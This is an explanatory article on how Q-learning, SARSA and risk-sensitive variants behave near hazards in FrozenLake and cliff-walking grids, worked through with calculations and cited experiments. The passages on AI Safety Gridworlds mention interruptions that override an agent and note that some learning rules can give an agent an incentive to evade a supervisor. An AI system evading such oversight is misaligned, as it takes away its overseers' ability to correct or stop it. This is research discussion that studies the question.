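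Even when Q-learning fully converges, it learns only the best policy for the rewards the programmer chose. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes Q-learning runs on Russell and Norvig's 4×3 grid, with a slip probability of 0.35. The goal was for the agent to learn either of two very cautious policies that never risk slipping into the bad exit. It soon did so with rewards designed to favour those policies, but with the usual +1 and −1 at the exits, its policy stayed slightly different from them on average over 50 runs, because those rewards favour other policies.

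### Nothing to learn from until the first success

FrozenLake gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. If the Q-table starts at zero, every update target before then is 0 + γ · 0 = 0, so the updates don't change the table. The agent learns nothing from falling into a hole at this stage, because a hole has the same value, 0, as everything else.

Until its first success, an agent that breaks ties at random acts at random, whatever the value of ε. Its probability of reaching the goal in an episode is 1.4%, calculated in the same way as for the best policy. The first success takes about 72 episodes on average, and about a quarter of agents will have learned nothing after 100. Breaking ties by taking the first action in the list is worse. In FrozenLake that action is "left", so except when it explores, the agent slides up and down the left-hand column until it falls into the hole at the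 bottom.

The first success changes only the estimate for the action the agent took in cell 14, the only cell from which it can enter the goal. With α = 0.1, that estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. The next time the agent moves from cell 13 to cell 14, the estimate for the action it took in cell 13 rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099, assuming a discount factor of 0.99. Value spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. Falling into a hole can lower a cell's estimates only after they have risen above zero, so the agent learns to avoid holes near the goal before those near the start.

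A penalty for each step removes the problem of identical values. In Georgiev and colleagues' grids, every action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so even a purely greedy agent explores. On one grid without slips, the greedy agent first reached the goal after 1,602 moves, while a random agent took about 45,000 on average.

On larger maps, the agent may never reach the goal even once. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 36×36 version of FrozenLake in which about a third of the cells are holes and the route to the goal is 123 cells long. With a slip probability of 0.3, PPO never reached the goal in 20 million training steps, so it had no reward to learn from. PPO is a different algorithm from Q-learning, but both must reach a reward before they can learn from it.

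Finding a reward early can also mislead the agent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, put a second goal on a slippery 8×8 map, worth only 0.25 but much closer to the start than the main one. Some agents settled on the nearby goal. Fewer did when ε fell more slowly during training, which gave them more time to find the better one.

### Why the largest estimate tends to be too high

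The target uses the largest estimate in the new cell, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose all four actions in a cell are worth 0.3, but each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The largest will be 0.4 unless all four are low, which happens one time in 16. Its average is 0.3875, so the target is on average nearly 0.09 too high, even though no single estimate is biased. The next update passes the error on to the neighbouring cell.

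Slips make the value estimates noisy. Outcomes vary most beside holes, where an action may lead to a good position or to nothing, so the estimates there can be especially unreliable. Fox and colleagues compare the resulting overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize the most. They add that an agent that mostly follows its greedy policy partly corrects the error, because it visits overrated cells more often and collects more data there.

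Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) removes the cause by keeping two tables, A and B. At each step the agent updates one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, it uses A to select the best action in the new cell but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_A(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*)), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A in s′

An action whose value is too high in table A by chance is no more likely than the others to have too high a value in table B, so the average target in the example is 0.3, as it should be. However, each table receives only half of the updates. When one action really is better than the rest, table A will also sometimes select the wrong one, which makes the target too low on average.

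Fox and colleagues tested both methods on an 8×8 grid with walls but no hazards. After each move, the agent could slide into a neighbouring cell, with probability 0.15 for each adjacent cell and 0.05 for each diagonal one. The learning rate on the nth try was 1/n^0.8, and each of the 100 runs lasted 250,000 updates. They also tried a rule that replaces the maximum with the average over all actions. This rule evaluates random behaviour, so it can't learn the best policy, but it performed better than Q-learning early in training. They argue that this is because Q-learning's first updates are based on very few samples and have to be undone by later ones.

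G-learning starts close to the average and gradually shifts to the maximum. It did better than both Q-learning and double Q-learning on the grids where the penalty for each step was random too. The paper that introduced G-learning doesn't report the same clear lead for the grid where slips were the only noise, so overestimation may matter less there.

### Success rates on FrozenLake

On the default 4×4 map, the best possible average score is about 0.74 within 100 steps, but it rises when slips are rarer. Drăgan, Monnet and colleagues (2022) reduced the slip probability to 20% in *Quantum Reinforcement Learning for Solving a Stochastic Frozen Lake Environment*, and their optimal policy averaged 0.85 over 1,000 episodes. An average of 0.80 would therefore be respectable on their version, even though no policy can reach it on the default map.

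Lee and colleagues recently tested plain Q-learning on the 8×8 map, for which ZhiqingXiao calculated a maximum of about 0.91 within 200 steps. They trained agents for 2 million steps with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps and then stayed there. After each move, the agents updated the table using one stored move picked at random from the last 10,000.

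Across 32 runs, the final greedy policies reached the goal in 47.8% of episodes on average, little more than half the highest possible rate. The other 52% of episodes ended in a fall or ran out of time, and Lee and colleagues don't separate the two.

Their main interest was a modification called reward inflation, which multiplies rewards by a factor that grows during training, so that recent successes count for more than old ones. They evaluated the greedy policy every 10,000 steps, which also gives its average success rate over the whole of training:

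| Growth in rewards per 100,000 steps | Final success rate (± standard deviation across runs) | Average over training (± standard deviation across runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain Q-learning) | 0.478 ± 0.132 | 0.407 ± 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.520 ± 0.109 | 0.422 ± 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.585 ± 0.030 | 0.482 ± 0.015 |
| 1,000% | 0.594 ± 0.031 | 0.484 ± 0.018 |
| 5,000% | 0.574 ± 0.035 | 0.474 ± 0.019 |

For plain Q-learning, the final success rates vary widely between runs, but the averages over training are almost the same. This suggests that each run's greedy policy kept getting better and worse, so the final score depended on when training stopped. A fixed learning rate on a slippery grid would produce this pattern. If some runs had learned better policies than others and kept them, their averages would differ too.

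But noise probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. With strong inflation, the runs end up close together, but at about 0.59 rather than 0.91. The discount factor may lower the scores a little, as it does on the 4×4 map. The handling of timeouts may also lower them, because the agents treated running out of time as worth 0, the same as a fall, even though they couldn't tell from the cell number how much time was left. Limited exploration may contribute too, since by the second half of training only one move in a hundred was random.

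All of these runs used the same learning rate, so they can't show how much of the shortfall it caused. Repeating the plain version with a rate that falls to zero would help measure this. If noise is the main problem, the final scores should rise toward 0.91 and vary less between runs. If the runs have similar scores but still average around 0.5, the cause must be something else, most likely how the agents explored or how they valued time.

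## Does Q-learning keep a safe distance from hazards?

Q-learning learns to keep away from a hazard if slips make the cells beside it dangerous, but not if the only danger is its own random exploration. Slips are part of the environment, so they affect the outcomes that Q-learning averages. Q-learning's target leaves out the agent's exploration, so the agent can learn a route that would be ideal without exploration and still keep entering the hazard when it explores.

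### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this question with a task called cliff walking. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* implements it on a board with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. In the original task, the agent never slips.

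The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge row, directly above the cliff. Going one row higher takes 15 moves.

Sutton and Barto trained a Q-learning agent and a SARSA agent, both with an exploration rate of 0.1. SARSA is an on-policy method, which means it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. The Q-learning agent learned the edge route, while the SARSA agent learned a longer route through the upper part of the board. During training, the Q-learning agent collected less reward per episode despite its shorter route, because it sometimes fell.

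The agent takes a random action with probability 0.1, and one of the four possible actions leads onto the cliff, so it falls with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 on each move beside the cliff. Eleven cells on the edge route touch the cliff, counting the start, so roughly 24% of attempts to cross end in a fall.

All of these falls come from exploration, so Q-learning is more dangerous than SARSA on this board only during training. With ε set to 0 after training, neither agent falls. The Q-learning agent reaches the goal in 13 moves, and the SARSA agent takes longer.

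Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, found the same contrast with an exploration rate (ε) of 0.3 on a similar board, where a fall ends the episode. Jensen also ran Q-learning with rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the agents that explored more earned less. The agent that never explored still learned the best route because this board has only one reward.

### What each method counts

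The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five things that each update uses. Both methods move the old estimate toward a target in the same way, and they differ only in the last term:

| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over all actions a′ |
| SARSA | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q(s′, a′)), where a′ is the action the agent takes next |

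The action values near the edge show why this changes the route. Suppose there is no discounting or slipping, and the agent follows the best policy after its next move. In an edge cell five moves from the goal, moving right is worth −5, and moving up or left is worth −7. Moving down is worth −113, with 100 lost for the fall and 13 for starting again. In the cell directly above, moving right or down is worth −6, and moving up or left is worth −8.

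Q-learning values each cell by its best action. SARSA uses whichever action comes next, so on average it values a cell by the mix of actions that the agent takes there. With ε = 0.1, that gives:

| Cell | Value in Q-learning's target | Average value in SARSA's target |
|---|---|---|
| On the edge | −5 | −7.8 |
| One row higher | −6 | −6.1 |

Q-learning gives the route along the hazard's edge a higher value than the row above, whereas SARSA ranks them the other way round. A single update is enough to reverse the ranking, and the gap in value between the two routes widens as SARSA propagates the penalties from exploration back to earlier states.

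SARSA learns a safer path because of rare events. In the edge cell, its target is usually almost the same as Q-learning's, but one time in 40 the next action is "down" and the target is more than 100 points lower. Expected SARSA, a variant, avoids this noise by averaging over the possible next actions instead of sampling one.

### Adding slips to the cliff

Now suppose that moves slip sideways, as they do in FrozenLake. An agent heading right along the edge falls with probability (1 − q)/2 when it takes its chosen action. When it explores, it picks each of the four actions equally often. "Down" then leads onto the cliff with probability q, "left" and "right" with probability (1 − q)/2 each, and "up" never does. These probabilities add up to 1, so a random action ends in a fall a quarter of the time, whatever q is. The total chance of falling per move is therefore

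(1 − ε)(1 − q)/2 + ε/4

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent's chance of falling on each move along the edge is 0.045 + 0.025 = 0.07. Q-learning's values reflect a chance of only 0.05, because they are calculated as if the agent will keep heading right. Over ten moves on the edge, the agent would fall 52% of the time, compared with the 40% reflected in its values.

| Success rate q | Exploration rate ε | Actual chance of falling per move | Chance reflected in Q-learning's values |
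|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0295 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.333 |

The difference between the last two columns is ε(2q − 1)/4. It shrinks as the board gets more slippery and becomes negative below q = 1/2. In the last row, exploring makes a fall slightly less likely, because choosing to move right on a board this slippery is more dangerous than choosing a move at random.

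Q-learning leaves the edge route even when slips are rare. Going one row higher adds two moves, which lowers the score by 2 points. A fall lowers it by about 107 points on average, including the penalty and the lost progress, and the edge route has ten cells with a risk of falling that the higher route avoids. The higher route scores better once the chance of falling per move exceeds 2/(10 × 107), or about 0.19%. Slips alone reach that level when the slip probability is about 0.4%.

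At q = 0.9, a Q-learning agent with accurate values therefore stays out of the edge row. If it slips into that row, it steps straight back up at no risk.

The start cell is still a problem because the cliff is directly to its right. At q = 0.9, an agent that chooses "up" there slips onto the cliff 5% of the time. It could instead choose "left" and push against the edge of the board until it slips upward, but that takes 20 moves on average. Choosing "up" loses only about 6.6 points on average, including falls. An agent following the best policy therefore chooses "up" and falls about once every 18 episodes.

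On a more slippery board, "up" becomes more dangerous and the wait for an upward slip becomes shorter. Once q drops below about 0.83, the best policy chooses "left" at the start and never falls. This includes the slippery version that EnvPool describes, where the chosen move and the two perpendicular ones are equally likely. A fully trained agent can therefore fall less often on a more slippery board, because the extra slipping makes the safe choice score higher on average than "up".

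The best route can also depend on where the slips happen. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) uses a cliff board where a fall loses 50 points and icy weather makes slips more likely in six cells near the cliff. The short route is comparatively safe in clear weather, but ice often makes a detour through the upper rows better. The learner has to infer the weather from noisy measurements. An ordinary Q-table doesn't represent the weather, so it would have to use one route in all conditions.

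### When exploration counts as a slip

Q-learning would also allow for exploration if the random moves came from the environment. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, make this precise. They imagine a second environment that ignores the agent's choice with probability ε and picks a random action for it. Its transition probabilities are

P_ε(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) · P(s′ | s, a) + ε · (average of P(s′ | s, b) over all actions b)

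and they mix the rewards in the same way. They prove that the best policy in this second environment is also the best policy for an agent that explores at rate ε in the first one.

For the original cliff with ε = 0.1, the second environment is a slippery board where each move goes as intended 92.5% of the time and in each of the other three directions 2.5% of the time. Q-learning would learn to avoid the edge on that board, because each move along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall, far above the 0.19% at which the detour becomes the better route.

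The agent can follow the same path in gridworlds with and without slips, but Q-learning updates different values. If the agent falls because it chose "down" while exploring, Q-learning lowers the value of "down" and doesn't change the value of "right". If the agent chose "right" and slipped down, Q-learning lowers the value of "right", so the agent starts to treat walking along the edge as dangerous.

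The same detail affected an experiment by Leike and colleagues with Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that builds on Q-learning and estimates values with a neural network. In one of their grids, an interruption can override the agent's actions and hold it in place until the episode ends. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory predicted, but this required Leike and colleagues to change their code so that it updated the value of the action the environment carried out rather than the one the agent proposed.

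### As exploration fades

Many training runs reduce ε over time. As ε approaches 0, the chance of falling in the formula approaches (1 − q)/2, the value Q-learning uses for every ε, so the difference between the two methods shrinks. SARSA converges to Q* if exploration fades to zero while the agent still tries every action in every cell infinitely often (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

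So on the original cliff, SARSA eventually moves to the edge as well. Exploration alone makes the detour worthwhile only while ε/4 is above 0.19%, or ε is above about 0.0075. A SARSA agent whose exploration rate stops falling at 0.01 would still have a slight incentive to keep its distance.

With slips, the two methods still converge to the same policy, but the policy no longer has to follow the edge. At q = 0.9, both methods avoid the edge row even after exploration ends, because the slips continue.

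Programmers can also train an agent with a fixed exploration rate ε and set it to 0 afterwards. Shani and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one exploration rate earns at least as much reward when the agent explores less. On the original cliff, a SARSA agent therefore loses no reward when exploration is switched off, but it keeps taking its longer route.

That longer route could be useful if the agent is later used on a more slippery board than the one it trained on. An agent that learned the edge route on a board without slips would fall in roughly 40% of its crossings at q = 0.9. A route one row higher leaves room for a slip, provided the agent has also learned to step back up from the edge. But SARSA keeps this distance because of its exploration rate, so the distance may not suit the new board.

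### An off-policy method that avoids the edge

G-learning, an off-policy method, can avoid the edge during training. Fox and colleagues tested it on a cliff without slips, with a penalty of 1 point for each move and 5 for a fall. With ε at 0.1, G-learning avoided the edge even more than Expected SARSA over the first 250,000 updates. It also approached the correct values faster than Q-learning or Expected SARSA.

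G-learning replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with a soft average. When all four actions are equally likely by default, its value for the new cell, in terms of reward, is

(1/β) · log(average of e^(β · G(s′, a′)) over all actions a′)

where G is its estimate for each action. Raising β moves the result from the plain average toward the maximum. We can apply it to the two cells from the earlier example:

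| β | On the edge | One row higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −7.4 | −6.9 |
| 1 | −6.1 | −6.6 |

The higher cell looks better than the edge at β = 0.25 but worse at β = 1. Fox and colleagues raised β in proportion to the number of updates, and it had reached only 0.25 after 250,000 updates. G-learning therefore avoids the edge early in training, when a nearly random policy would be dangerous there, and gradually turns into Q-learning.

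This caution is limited. One bad action among four can lower the soft average by at most log(4/3)/β, or about 0.29/β, compared with averaging the other three alone, so once a fall is bad enough, making it ten times worse barely changes the result. SARSA's average has no such limit, so a larger penalty keeps pushing the agent further from the hazard.

### Whisky and gold

In the whisky and gold grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can change its own exploration rate. It earns 50 points for reaching the gold, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink whisky for 5 points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

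After drinking, the agent takes its best action only 32.5% of the time, and each of the other three 22.5% of the time. In open space, it therefore moves toward the gold at about a tenth of its normal speed. It loses roughly 10 points per cell of distance instead of 1, so the reward from the whisky doesn't make up for even one extra cell.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow in a gridworld where the agent can drink whisky on its way to the gold. The whisky gives 5 points but makes the agent's later moves more random. The exploration rate before drinking was fixed at 0.2. The version with the Q-learning update drank the whisky and earned less than the version with the SARSA update, which learned to walk around it. Q-learning's target counts the 5 points but ignores the random moves that follow, because it assumes that the agent will walk straight to the gold even after drinking,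 while SARSA's target includes those moves.

Rainbow, the Q-learning agent, normally adds up the rewards from several moves before using its estimate of the best action. Leike and colleagues set this to a single move, because with three moves the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which would have hidden the problem. Those three moves include any random ones the agent made, so the learning target reflects part of the damage from exploration.

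Leike and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is incomplete. It studies agents whose chosen actions can be replaced before they are carried out, and distinguishes two versions of SARSA. One uses the next action the agent carries out, so it takes the replacements into account. The other uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy before any replacement. This second version is also on-policy, but it ignores the replacements and converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

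Q-learning therefore accounts for random moves only if they enter its update target. By this reasoning, Q-learning would avoid the whisky if drinking made the floor slippery, so that the random moves were part of the environment's dynamics. The drunk agent would choose "right", the environment would often move it elsewhere, and Q-learning would give "right" a lower value as a result.

Langlois and Everitt also point out that ignoring replaced actions can be useful, because an agent that does so has no incentive to evade a supervisor who sometimes overrides it. But the agent also won't learn to avoid damage that makes it worse at carrying out its own decisions, as in the whisky example.

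### A cliff with gusts of wind

Q-learning kept its distance from a hazard in the environment in a recent experiment. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) built a grid called WindyCliff, 300 cells wide and 150 high. The start and the goal are 20 columns apart on the bottom row, and the rest of that row is cliff. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling off the cliff, and 0 for any other move. A fall also returns the agent to the start. After each action, a gust pushes the agent down three cells with probability 0.005.

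The Q-learning agents trained for 600,000 steps with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and were then tested with exploration switched off. They settled on a 28-step path. Twenty of those steps cover the horizontal distance, which leaves four up and four down. The path therefore runs four rows above the cliff, and a single three-cell gust towards the cliff would leave the agent one row above it.

The rewards explain this margin. In any of the first three rows above the cliff, one gust is enough to push the agent off. Over the 19 columns of cliff, the chance of falling is about 9%, for an expected loss of about 9 points, which is more than the discounted reward for reaching the goal. Climbing to the fourth row instead of the first adds six steps and reduces the discounted goal reward by about 6%. Two gusts close together could still push the agent off from there, but the chance is only about 0.1% per crossing.

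The result fits the distinction between slips and exploration, because the margin matches the length of a gust. It doesn't test that distinction directly, because Zhou and colleagues, who were studying learning speed, had no SARSA agent for comparison. They found that returning the agent to the start at random during training could speed up learning without changing the path it settled on. These returns produced no update, so, like exploration, they affected which cells the agent visited but not what it learned to treat as dangerous.

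The experiments also measured steps to the goal rather than falls. The path length shows that the learned policy keeps the agent far enough from the cliff to withstand one gust, but not how often the agent fell during training. Half of its training moves were random, and in the row directly above the cliff, exploration alone gives a 12.5% chance of falling on each move.

The discount factor also changes the safety margin. When Zhou and colleagues computed the best paths exactly, lower discount factors gave longer routes that stayed further from the cliff, because they shrink the distant goal reward more than the penalty for a fall that could happen on the next move. On FrozenLake, discounting favours taking risks to save time, so the same discount factor can make Q-learning more cautious on one board and less cautious on another.

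## Can a different objective make Q-learning more cautious?

Q-learning avoids a hazard only to the extent that doing so raises its average reward. On the slippery cliff at q = 0.9, the best policy by that standard still falls about once every 18 episodes. More training won't change this, so a programmer who wants a more careful agent has to change what the agent maximises.

### Raising the price of a fall

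The simplest change is to penalize falling into a hole. By default, FrozenLake gives a fall a reward of 0, the same as running out of time. Gymnasium lets users set the rewards for the goal, a hole and ordinary ice, and changing them from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −C, 0) penalizes each fall by C.

Without discounting or a step limit, the best attempt reaches the goal with probability 14/17 and falls with probability 3/17, so it is worth

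14/17 − 3C/17

An agent that stays in the top row forever gets 0. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if C is below 14/3, or about 4.67.

Penalties below that threshold don't make the best policy any safer. Every attempt that ends does so in the goal or in a hole, so a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected return of p − C(1 − p), which is highest for the policy with the highest p, whatever C is. At C = 4.6 the agent should behave exactly as it would with no penalty and fall in 18% of episodes, while at C = 4.7 it should never leave the top row.

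A penalty has a more gradual effect on a board with a detour. On the cliff board, where a fall loses the agent 100 points and some progress, going one row higher improves the expected return once the chance of falling exceeds about 0.19% per move. Reducing the 100-point penalty to 10 would raise that threshold to about 1.2%.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that a penalty for accidents leaves their probability unknown. They also doubt that the penalty belongs in the reward. In their example, a chemical plant's reward is its yield, and counting an explosion as lost yield seems inappropriate if people could die.

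### Planning for the worst slip

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version of Q-learning that ignores the average and looks for the policy with the best worst case. Written for rewards, its update is

Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ), with the maximum over all actions a′

The table starts with high values, and each estimate can only decrease. The algorithm has no learning rate because it doesn't average anything. If an action beside a hole leads to a fall once in a thousand tries, that one fall permanently sets the action's estimate.

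On default FrozenLake, this objective ranks all actions equally. Every action has a worst case of 0, because a long enough run of bad slips can keep the agent from the goal whatever it does. With any hole penalty, even 0.001, the best policy is to stay in the top row, since from every lower cell some run of slips ends in a hole.

A worst-case objective treats any possible slip as certain, so making slips rarer doesn't change the agent's policy. If lava carries a penalty, the agent avoids a narrow bridge at q = 1/3 and still avoids it at q = 0.99, where it would survive a five-cell crossing 95% of the time.

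When slips can go in any direction, a worst-case objective may not even favour staying still. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their own method on a grid where 21% of moves went in one of the three directions the agent hadn't chosen. Every policy on that grid has the same worst case, so a worst-case objective gives a careful policy and a reckless one the same value.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

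Risk-sensitive objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Ortega (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simple one that Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed in 2002. Write δ for the difference between Q-learning's target and its old estimate. Ordinary Q-learning adds αδ to the estimate. The risk-sensitive version uses

- α(1 − κ)δ if the outcome was better than expected (δ ≥ 0)
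- α(1 + κ)δ if it was worse (δ < 0)

where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent cautious, and at κ = 0.5 a disappointment moves the estimate three times as far as an equally large pleasant surprise.

The action from earlier has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for a fall. Its average is 0.3, but at κ = 0.5 the estimate settles at 0.18, which would be the average if the agent fell 60% of the time instead of a third. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the more general effect, which is that transforming δ in effect changes the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

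If the same cell had a safe action worth 0.25, the agent would switch to it once κ exceeded about 0.23. At κ = 0.9, the risky action's estimate is only 0.04, so the agent would give up nearly all of its expected reward to avoid that action. The rule also reacts to every outcome that is worse than expected, including slips that only waste time. As Geibel and Wysotzki point out, there is no explicit formula for how κ affects the values, so the programmer can't tell from κ how often the agent will fall.

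Other measures apply to the total reward of an episode. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share w of episodes, for example the worst 10%. On FrozenLake, the best attempt falls in 3/17 of episodes. If w is larger than that, the worst share contains all the falls and some successes, and its average is

(w − 3/17 − 3C/17) / w

This is positive only if C is below 17w/3 − 1. If the objective counts only the worst 10% of episodes, which are all falls, the agent gains nothing by leaving the top row, even without a penalty.

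CVaR is awkward to combine with a Q-table, since the best action can depend on what has already happened in the episode. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that avoids this problem, the entropic risk measure. For a total reward X it is

−(1/β) · log(average of e^(−βX))

A β near 0 gives the ordinary average, and a very large β gives the worst case. Without discounting, their version of Q-learning changes the estimate by

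α(1 − e^(−βδ))

At β = 1, an outcome 3 points better than expected raises the estimate by 0.95α, while one 3 points worse lowers it by about 19α. The table provably converges to the best risk-averse values under certain conditions, including that every policy eventually ends the episode. FrozenLake without a step limit breaks that condition, because an agent can stay in the top row forever.

The board is small enough to work out what each objective would recommend anyway:

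| Objective | Highest hole penalty at which trying is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.67 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 3.67 |
| CVaR, worst half of episodes | 1.83 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.37 |
| CVaR, worst quarter of episodes | 0.42 |
| Worst case | None |

These objectives only change how readily the agent gives up. None of them leads to a safer way across the ice, because among policies that keep trying, the one that succeeds most often also falls least often.

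If each step has a negative reward, too much aversion to risk can make the value of every action minus infinity, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing between them. At q = 0.9, the only risk-free way out of the cliff's start cell is to wait for an upward slip, which happens on 5% of moves. Once β exceeds about 0.05, the rare very long waits dominate the entropic measure and the value of this plan becomes minus infinity. The other actions reach minus infinity at even smaller β because they risk repeated falls. Su and colleagues note that values stay finite only if β is small enough. They also provide an algorithm for entropic value at risk, a related measure that always stays finite.

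### Choosing between routes with the same average

Objectives like these can make a real difference on boards where a safe route and a risky one have similar average rewards. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) built such a board from the cliff-walking grid. Their agent moved in a random direction with some fixed probability. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling, and either event ended the episode. They adjusted the slip probability and the discount factor until the short route along the cliff and the safer detour had similar average rewards.

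Their method uses second-order stochastic dominance to compare policies. Pick a threshold η and measure how far below it the total reward X falls on average, counting episodes above the threshold as 0:

F₂(η) = average of max(η − X, 0)

One policy dominates another if its shortfall is no larger than the other's at every threshold. With this definition, the programmer doesn't have to choose a risk level such as β or w. During training, the method repeatedly looks for a policy that improves on the current one by this standard.

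They compared the dominance-based method with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly to raise its average reward. The two learned policies had almost equal average returns, 0.484 and 0.479, but the REINFORCE policy was more likely to fall. The dominance-based policy also had a consistently smaller shortfall across the thresholds.

REINFORCE's objective gave it almost no reason to prefer the detour, so it didn't fail at its own task. The result shows that an agent can be safer without losing average reward if the board allows it, but it shows little about boards where the safer route earns less. A policy can't dominate another that has a higher average, so the detour could never dominate a cliff route that clearly earned more. Dominance is therefore the least cautious of these objectives, and it can't require the agent to give up average reward for safety. The experiment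 also used policy-gradient methods, so it doesn't show how well a Q-table would learn the same preference.

### Setting a limit on the chance of a fall

Geibel and Wysotzki keep the reward and the risk separate. They define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, their term for a hazard cell that ends the episode. The agent then has to solve

maximise the expected reward, subject to P(entering a hazard cell) ≤ ω

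where the user chooses ω. This is a constrained MDP, an MDP with a limit on a second quantity besides the reward.

Their agent learns two tables. The first, Q, holds ordinary action values. The second, Q̄, holds the estimated risk of each action, which the agent learns in the same way from a signal that is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, without discounting. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

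ξ · Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

Training starts with ξ = 0, so at first the agent learns only to minimise risk. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step, giving the reward more influence, until the risk in some cell exceeds ω.

The test used a 6×6 grid with hazards along the left and bottom edges, one goal in the far corner, and another close to the hazards. With the 21% slip probability and a risk limit of 13%, the policy with the highest average reward exceeded the limit in two cells, from which it took a risky path to the nearer goal. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit everywhere, and its average value was slightly lower, at 0.442 compared with 0.46. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that also stayed within the limit everywhere.

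If both tables use the same discount factor, this method amounts to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for falling into a hole, or about 1.56 at ξ = 0.64. The advantage is that the user specifies an acceptable risk and the algorithm searches for a penalty that meets it.

On FrozenLake, this search runs into the jump at 14/3. Suppose the agent may fall in at most 5% of episodes from the start cell. Even with the best policy for crossing, it falls more often than that, and if it stays in the top row it never reaches the goal. The best it can do is choose at random before its first move, attempting the crossing in 28% of episodes and waiting in the top row in the rest. It then falls in 5% of episodes and reaches the goal in 23%. Each crossing is as dangerous as before, and the agent meets the limit only because it doesn't attempt to cross in most episodes.

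The agent also has to remember the result of the toss. If it tossed again on every move, it would eventually leave the top row in every episode. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best constrained policies generally involve randomness and change over time, but they restrict their algorithm to fixed, deterministic policies to keep the agent efficient and predictable. Under that restriction, an agent with a 5% limit on FrozenLake never tries to reach the goal.

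A limit can also be impossible to meet. No policy on FrozenLake could satisfy a 13% limit from every cell, because even the safest action in cell 6 leads into a hole a third of the time.

Many newer algorithms adjust the penalty for a violation during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. On FrozenLake, such an agent could keep switching between crossing every time and never crossing as the penalty rises above and falls below 14/3. Its violations, averaged over training, might stay within the limit even though many individual policies exceeded it.

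In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) found similar swings on a FrozenLake grid, although their agents had the different task of spreading their visits and actions as evenly as possible while keeping a safety cost below a limit. In the last 1,000 rounds of training, an algorithm with an adjustable weight on the safety cost produced policies within 0.01 of meeting the limit only 51% of the time. A fixed penalty on the square of any excess raised this to 92%. Once the penalty was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further mostly slowed training.

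### Letting an adversary choose the slips

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, take a different approach. They imagine that, with some fixed probability, an adversary takes control and makes the worst possible move. Write ρ for that probability. The value of a cell is then

V(s) = (1 − ρ) · max Q(s, a) + ρ · min Q(s, a)

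They prove that one of the best policies against this adversary always takes the same action in a given cell, so the agent doesn't need to randomise.

*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with this value. The adversary exists only in the calculation, so the agent can prepare for slips on a board that has none. In the earlier example of two neighbouring cells on the slip-free cliff, the target with ρ = 0.1 is −15.8 for the edge cell and −6.2 for the cell above it. SARSA's average targets with 10% exploration were −7.8 and −6.1, so the adversary lowers the edge cell's value much more than random moves do.

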